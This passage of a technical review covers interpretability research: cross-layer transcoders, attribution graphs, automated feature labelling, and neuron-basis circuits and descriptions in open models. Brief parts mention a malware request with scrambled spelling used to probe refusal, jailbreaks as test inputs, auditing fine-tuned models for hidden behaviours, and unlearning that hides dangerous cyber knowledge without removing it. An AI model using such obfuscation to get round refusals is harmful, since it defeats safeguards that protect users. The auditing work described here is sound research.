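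Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also reconstructed the model's behaviour about as well as SAEs of the same sparsity, or better. But the fixed weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the original MLP block only to the extent that the transcoder computes outputs the same way the block does.

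### Anthropic's replacement model

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to a whole model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If **a**_k contains the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, the estimated MLP output at layer *l* is

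**ŷ**_l = W_(1→l) **a**₁ + W_(2→l) **a**₂ + … + W_(l→l) **a**_l,

with a separate decoder matrix W for every pair of layers. Training minimises the squared error at all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept may need a new feature at every step. For example, given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. This makes a graph much easier to read, but it can hide steps that the original model takes.

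The team trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They substituted the transcoders' features for all the MLP blocks to build a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the score.

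The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on each token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

### From a prompt to a graph

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor substitute for it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model, and draw the attribution graph from that:

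1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, and add the reconstruction error at each layer and token as a constant.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their saved values.
4. Draw the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely outputs as nodes.
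5. Give each edge a value equal to the source's activation times its weight on the target.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

After steps 2 and 3, the output matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The steps are useful because they make everything between one feature and the next linear, so a feature's input, before its own threshold, is the sum of the edges that enter it.

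Pruning has to account for indirect influence. The team first rescales the edges entering each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose that "Texas" features supply half the input to the output "Austin", and "Dallas" features supply 60% of the input to "Texas" and 10% of the input to "Austin" directly. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

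A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. What remains can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could identify the state first and then recall its capital.

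The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features about Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that favour the names of capital cities. These two groups together favour "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The shorter route is a direct edge from the "Dallas" group to the "say Austin" group.

The researchers grouped several features into the "Texas" supernode. Each feature responds to a different kind of text related to Texas, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers chose this and the other groupings before running any interventions.

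Setting the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal activation weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), both state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead led to answers that were not capitals.

In the more demanding test, the researchers replaced Texas with another place. They ran similar prompts about other cities, identified the features that corresponded to "Texas", and switched those on in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features.

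| New features | City in the source prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain these answers, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and the intervention changes only the intermediate step. The result supports a two-step process in the original model, although the memorised link probably contributes too. Places outside the United States needed a much stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest is because they fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

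A graph can also suggest an unexpected mechanism. The same study gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line, ending in "a powerful habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

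### How far the interventions confirm the graphs

The Dallas experiment tests whether large groups of features cause broad changes in the output. Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic checks, comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the actual effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72.

They then made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over more layers, so a graph is more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

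Some interventions provide less evidence than they seem to. The method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so a direct effect on a feature before that layer has to agree with the graph. The researchers also tried several layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. Changes in the final answer are better evidence, because the method does not guarantee them.

An addition problem shows how predictions can be right in general but wrong in detail. On "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It seems to have kept the estimate in the nineties and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but it produced 91.

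### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from the successful cases, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does.

The most serious gap is that a graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to a token, only what information the head carried from that token to another. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed an earlier "Aunt", which is the main thing an account of induction should explain. Likewise, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter beside the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified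 that option as correct.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. They have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in which the spelling and capitalization were scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher must know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

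Each graph describes a single prompt, and its features may not reappear on another. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This is another form of feature splitting. Li and Subramani similarly found little reuse of features across prompts for the same task.

Fixed weights between features were meant to help with this problem, but they proved hard to interpret in large models. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that never fire together can still have a large weight between them by accident. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together removes many of these accidental connections, but it also tends to remove real ones in which one feature suppresses another. The weights were much clearer when Ameisen and colleagues considered only features involved in addition.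 For instance, features for a sum ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

Finally, the graphs depend on human labels. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that this work takes a few hours per circuit, even for prompts with only tens of words. The labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can check features for refusal or unfamiliar names this completely.

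### Adding attention to the graphs

A head's attention to an earlier token depends on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Each vector is approximately a sum of contributions from features, so the dot product is a sum over pairs of features, one at each token. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair might be a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the passage and a feature at "Sally" that represents the previous word being "Aunt".

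Ameisen and colleagues had already described this approach but worried about the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. The computation may also be spread across several heads, so studying one at a time could be misleading. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, described a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between these pairs of features and added the results to attribution graphs.

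### Automating the reading

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open models and a website for exploring the graphs. The tools made graphs easier to produce, but people still had to group and label the features.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model for that job. GPT-5 mini described each feature in a graph of Gemma-2-2B, based on five pieces of text that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the others in batches, and merged or removed groups in a final pass. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents.

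On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were about as interpretable as the human ones. Given a group's description, a language model picked out which of ten features belonged to it 81% of the time when the system had grouped the top 50 features, compared with 67% for the human groups. Accuracy at identifying the text that activated a group was about 82% for both.

The researchers also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini had each question in its input and could presumably answer it, so it may have been biased toward finding the expected step. But suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which suggests that the groups had not just been given plausible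 labels.

The method worked less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It ignores each feature's layer and position in the prompt, and the edges between features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections directly. It measures how much each word in the prompt contributed to a unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each possible answer. It then groups units with similar profiles of these contributions, has one language model describe each group, and tests whether another model can predict the profile from the description.

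ADAG's published tests use neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method can also work with features. On questions about state capitals, its descriptions predicted the influence of the input words about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the human labels. ADAG's descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output (0.81 compared with 0.65). The comparison may favour ADAG, because it generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best.

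When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can search for mechanisms without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and used another language model to select ten for human review, two of which were interesting. In one passage, a highway "begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the passage had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river. The researchers took this as a sign of planning, but did not report an intervention to test it.

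Longer texts need another kind of simplification, so *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from turn-averaged features. In one test, a system prompt had 12 paragraphs of different instructions, and each of eight questions called for the instructions in one paragraph. Each question increased the share of influence from that paragraph compared with a neutral question. The test was small, and the prompt was designed to keep the instructions distinct.

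*Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, instead merged the graphs for individual tokens into one graph per response, then combined the graphs for responses from the same model. It used small open models because the chat models in its main experiments lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. One of the small models had no transcoders either, so the researchers analysed its responses with a related model. They present the combined graphs as a description of which concepts recur, not as evidence of what causes the responses.

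## Circuits and descriptions built from plain neurons: the results of 2026

In Marks and colleagues' subject-verb experiment, circuits of features were much smaller than circuits of neurons, but many of what they called neurons were coordinates of vectors such as an MLP block's output, not units in its hidden layer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden-layer neurons, and the advantage of features disappeared. Later in 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that most neurons in current models can be understood one at a time.

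### Before and after the output projection

An MLP block first computes the activations of its hidden neurons. A matrix called the output projection then turns them into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has its own fixed output vector **w**, so with activations h the block's output is

h₁**w**₁ + h₂**w**₂ + … + h_n**w**_n.

A circuit can use either the activations h or the coordinates of the final vector as its nodes. Suppose that one neuron alone produces some behaviour, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The projection turns its activation into a contribution of (0.6, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8) to the final vector, so a circuit of activations needs one node, while a circuit of coordinates needs all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this study, the final vector has 4,096 coordinates, and each also includes contributions from thousands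 of other neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that the activations are a better choice than the block's output because they form a privileged basis. The block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning useful quantities with individual neurons during training. It applies no such function to the individual coordinates of its output.

The team used the same four kinds of subject-verb sentences as Marks and colleagues, with 300 pairs for finding circuits and 40 for testing them. When they scored nodes with integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

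Circuits of SAE features still needed slightly fewer nodes than circuits of neurons, but RelP, an attribution method that treats the nonlinear parts of a model as constants, closed this gap. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons also removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, so the circuit contained most of the mechanism.

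The SAE features came from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same model. The team tested them with the same sentences, metric and ablation as the neurons, and let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a node, which helps the SAEs. Neurons also did well when the team searched for circuits without using each sentence's singular or plural counterpart. Researchers often won't have such counterparts when they study behaviour outside a benchmark.

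The circuit is much less compact when its connections are counted too. The team ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. That is too many for a person to read, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

### The Dallas question with neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues then studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and neuron descriptions that an earlier project had generated automatically. RelP selected 257 neurons, each with an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the combined value of the five highest logits. The researchers had excluded 12 other neurons by hand.

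The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model and the units are different. The match is less impressive because the researchers knew the expected groups when they made the selection, which left out more than nine-tenths of the neurons.

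Steering provides better evidence. The team multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states, and every group except "state" could change the top answer in the way expected from its label. However, this steering only rescales activations that the prompt produced. Lindsey and colleagues had also inserted features from prompts about other places and obtained the matching capitals, which is a stricter test of the intermediate step.

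One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an effect across the whole set of 50 similar questions. According to its description, it responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals. By changing only this neuron's activation, the researchers could make the model favour the state over its capital, such as "Texas" over "Austin", on most questions. Few other neurons may be this reusable, since Li and Subramani found that only about 4% of a typical prompt's neuron circuit belonged to the circuit for the task.

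### A different explanation for cats and cars

These experiments show that neurons can form small circuits, but polysemantic neurons could do so too. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemanticity. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that the original examples came from.

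Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. *Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" in this combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so there is no reason to call it storage.

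The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to understand, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small networks should have combined unrelated concepts. Instead, they represented broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in these image networks, but a language model has to represent far more concepts, so its neurons could behave differently.

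Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends it to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

If recursive generalization is the right explanation, researchers can start from one of a neuron's meanings and look for its neighbours. This is unlikely to work under superposition, where knowing some of a neuron's meanings is almost no help in predicting the others, because the network could have combined concepts in many other ways.

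But people are good at finding links after the fact. A researcher could probably connect cats to cars in several ways, whether or not any of them played a role in the network. Watching a neuron change during training gives stronger evidence, because it shows the order in which the meanings appeared. Another useful control would be to mix the texts that activate two random neurons and see how often the same researchers or AI agents find a convincing link between the two sets.

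### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's best-known figure for language models is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Older neurons with a ReLU can't have negative activations, but most recent language models use gated neurons, which can. Such a neuron calculates two weighted sums of what it reads from the residual stream, the gate g and the value u. Its activation is

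SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86. When u is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream; when u is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the vector. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is only about −0.14, so the gate is almost closed and the activation stays small whatever the sign of u.

Studying a neuron's positive and negative activations separately makes sense because they have opposite effects on later layers. But separating them also makes a high score easier to reach. A neuron that responds to Colorado when positive and to cooking when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each, even though the neuron as a whole has two.

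The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand another 2% to 4%. He acknowledges how much these numbers depend on the definition of a job. Including weaker activations makes each job look broader. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to "MAGA" hats and people connected with him, and another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The numbers also depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

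Some neurons appeared to have a second function because of a fault in the auditing tool. It checked only the text before each activation, so it missed that the Titanic neuron was often active just before the word "boat". Cammarata considers the reason things share a neuron more important than a single score, but says he kept the figure because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

Several researchers were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

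### Ablating and describing neurons in a mixture-of-experts model

Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, and one shared expert processes every token.

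Tigges and colleagues first tested whether the model needs its weak activations. On each token, they kept the strongest activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Next, to find out what each neuron does when it is strongly active, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped occasions with similar connections into modes. Because the grouping depends on connections rather than on how similar the texts look, two passages that seem unrelated belong to the same mode if they activate the neuron through the same earlier neurons.

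Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all their effect on the model. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these usually had only a few modes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

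- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
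- **Writing new text.** The agents used descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation score measures how much of the restorable loss the predictions recover, so a score of 73% does not mean that a description captures 73% of everything the neuron does. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.12, of which at most 0.10 can be restored in this test. Predictions that recover 0.073 would score 73% but undo only 61% of the total increase.

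Detection is also easier against random text than in ordinary use. A vague description such as "US states" would be enough to tell most passages about Colorado from random ones. A typical neuron is also rarely strongly active. If a neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and a judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't, then among 100,000 passages the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly flag 4,995 others. Only about 2% of its positive answers would be right. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem with features when they reweighted their test to reflect ordinary text.

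The written passages are stronger evidence for the descriptions. To produce activations beyond the observed range, a description has to identify what drives the neuron, not just the topic of the texts where the neuron is active. But a passage that maximises one activation provides little information about weaker ones.

### One neuron that adds "John"

Neurons can also look inconsistent because researchers study the text that activates them and ignore what the neurons write to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study for Anthropic's Fellows Program, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases, but the automated description of its activating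 texts doesn't mention the name.

The researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret a neuron's output vector. The lens estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer affects later layers, averages the estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate the vector into words. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that some positions contribute very noisy estimates and released an improved version that mostly discards them. A noisy readout could make a clear output vector look meaningless, or hide a second meaning.

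Shone and Dunlap used the method to revisit three common objections to neurons:

- **Unrelated concepts.** A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Changes between layers.** The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If each layer used its own code, this would not work.
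- **Facts spread over many neurons.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was distributed but still readable.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It considers a neuron's contributions on each occasion separately, so a neuron that added unrelated concepts at different times could pass every time. The result also depends heavily on how a concept is defined. The "John" neuron has one function if we treat it as favouring a particular word, but at least two if we treat it as representing a person.

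A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether such neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose them from their descriptions, activating texts and J-lens readouts, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. SAE probes had similarly underperformed trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

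Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is simpler with neurons than with SAEs, since a neuron keeps its place in the model during fine-tuning and nobody has to train a new dictionary. The same approach suggested that most methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

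### Larger models need more neurons per token

The 92.2% result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token uses all of each MLP block. The group allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep.

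Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
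| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether this counts as becoming cleaner depends on the goal, because the falling share lets researchers ignore more of the model on any one token, while the rising number leaves them more to explain. Neither figure measures whether the remaining neurons are individually readable, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate separately.

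The limit also becomes stricter as models improve, because 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute change. This could explain some of the increase, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of twenty.

These numbers are compatible with the circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, while the sparsity test requires a model to keep nearly all its ability to predict text. Most of the 286,000 neurons would be irrelevant to any single such choice.

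The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than by the original one.

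### Help from the router

Mixture-of-experts models may also have unusually readable neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that their neurons were significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. Each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, which often have something in common, so a neuron that would otherwise respond to both law and cookery might never receive tokens about cookery.

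If so, some of the apparent order comes from the router. inneratom-ai checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by measuring how few distinct tokens produced a neuron's strongest activations. The expert neurons looked very selective on the tokens they normally receive, but they looked almost as selective when k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, sorted the tokens instead. The group has not repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

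Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits, and his 90% estimate comes from a dense model. The two findings may be consistent, because a method based mainly on strong activations could miss a difference that appears in weaker ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that gated neurons have helped dense models too, by letting them represent more concepts without activating more neurons at once.

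### Weak activations and unusual text

Nearly all the favourable results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to focus on these, since the ablation test shows that weak activations matter little to the average loss. But if weak activations mattered in only one conversation in 10,000, removing them would barely change the average, even if that conversation was the one an auditor cared about.

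A model's loss can also change only slightly when its abilities drop a lot, as the tests of GPT-4's SAE showed, so researchers need to test abilities as well as loss after the ablation.

The choice of text also matters for descriptions. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is most valuable where a model behaves unexpectedly, and asks what texts Goodfire used. The post proposes further tests on random strings of words, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A description of a Colorado neuron might work on travel articles but fail on a prompt that gives "Colorado" a new meaning.

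The post also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Many neuron descriptions could fail this test on ordinary text. If a passage is about Colorado, learning that a Colorado neuron is active adds very little. The "John" neuron passes more easily, because the prompt about the Gospel need not contain the name.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

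Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model without much spare capacity to store extra features in almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

The residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden layer of an MLP block does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 32 MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons that add their outputs to it. About 459,000 output vectors therefore share 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. A single block's hidden layer has no similar bottleneck, since it is wider than the stream it reads from.

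Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Interference can grow quickly. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. If 10,000 unrelated signals of strength 1 were active at once, their interference with one reading would typically total √10,000 / 64 ≈ 1.6, more than a real signal of strength 1. Real models must limit the number or strength of such signals, and a neuron that ignores small inputs can remove some of the remaining noise. Superposition among the neurons would add more interference where the model could otherwise remove it.

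Her last piece of evidence is a Goodfire method called VPD, which breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks were in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons. The argument depends on how well VPD identifies the true components, which is as hard to check as whether an SAE finds the true features.

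Anthropic's interpretability researchers had not adopted this view by August 2026. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with each neuron contributing to several features depending on the context. They also point out that even perfectly interpretable units would be connected by interference weights, like the accidental connections that Ameisen and colleagues found between transcoder features. Circuits made of neurons would also contain these weights.

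If Linsefors is right, the case for SAEs depends on where in the model researchers use them. Bricken et al. trained theirs on MLP neurons, where the SAE may have solved a problem that today's models mostly don't have. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. trained theirs on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Researchers could explain the stream by listing the neurons that wrote to it, but the list would be long, and attention heads also write to the stream.

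### Comparing neurons with the 2023 ratings and with SAEs

In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Almost everything about the tests has changed since then, so we can't conclude from the 90% in 2026 that the earlier researchers were wrong.

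The one-layer model had 512 neurons and no later MLP block, so each neuron had to help predict the next token directly. Qwen3-32B is far larger, and its neurons are gated. The person who rated the 2023 neurons saw samples from across each neuron's range of activation, while the 2026 audits focus on strong activations and count positive and negative ones separately. AI agents can also test many more ideas about a neuron than a person can in a few minutes, and can examine its connections as well as the texts that activate it. Each of these changes could raise the score.

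Researchers could separate some of these causes by running the new agents on the old one-layer model. If its neurons became readable, much of the change would be due to better tools. Otherwise, the models themselves would be the more likely cause, as Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 suggest for image networks. Researchers could also score Qwen3-32B's neurons with the 2023 procedure.

The 2023 study found SAE features far more interpretable than neurons when the same person, or the same version of Claude, judged both. The 2026 results show that neurons can now get good descriptions, but not that they have caught up with features, because descriptions of features might also score higher if agents wrote them. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as baselines. A fair comparison with SAEs would have the same agents describe neurons and features from the same layers of one model,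 and test the descriptions on the same passages, including weak activations and near misses.

Neurons and SAE features have been compared on equal terms only for circuit size. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested both with the same model, sentences and scoring procedure, and found no advantage for the SAEs in the MLP blocks once they used RelP. Their Dallas experiment is not an equal test, because the transcoder circuit came from a different model and people chose the groups in both studies. The team notes that Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoder with neurons only by keeping the most active neurons, rather than by ranking them by attribution, the method that made neuron circuits small in Llama.
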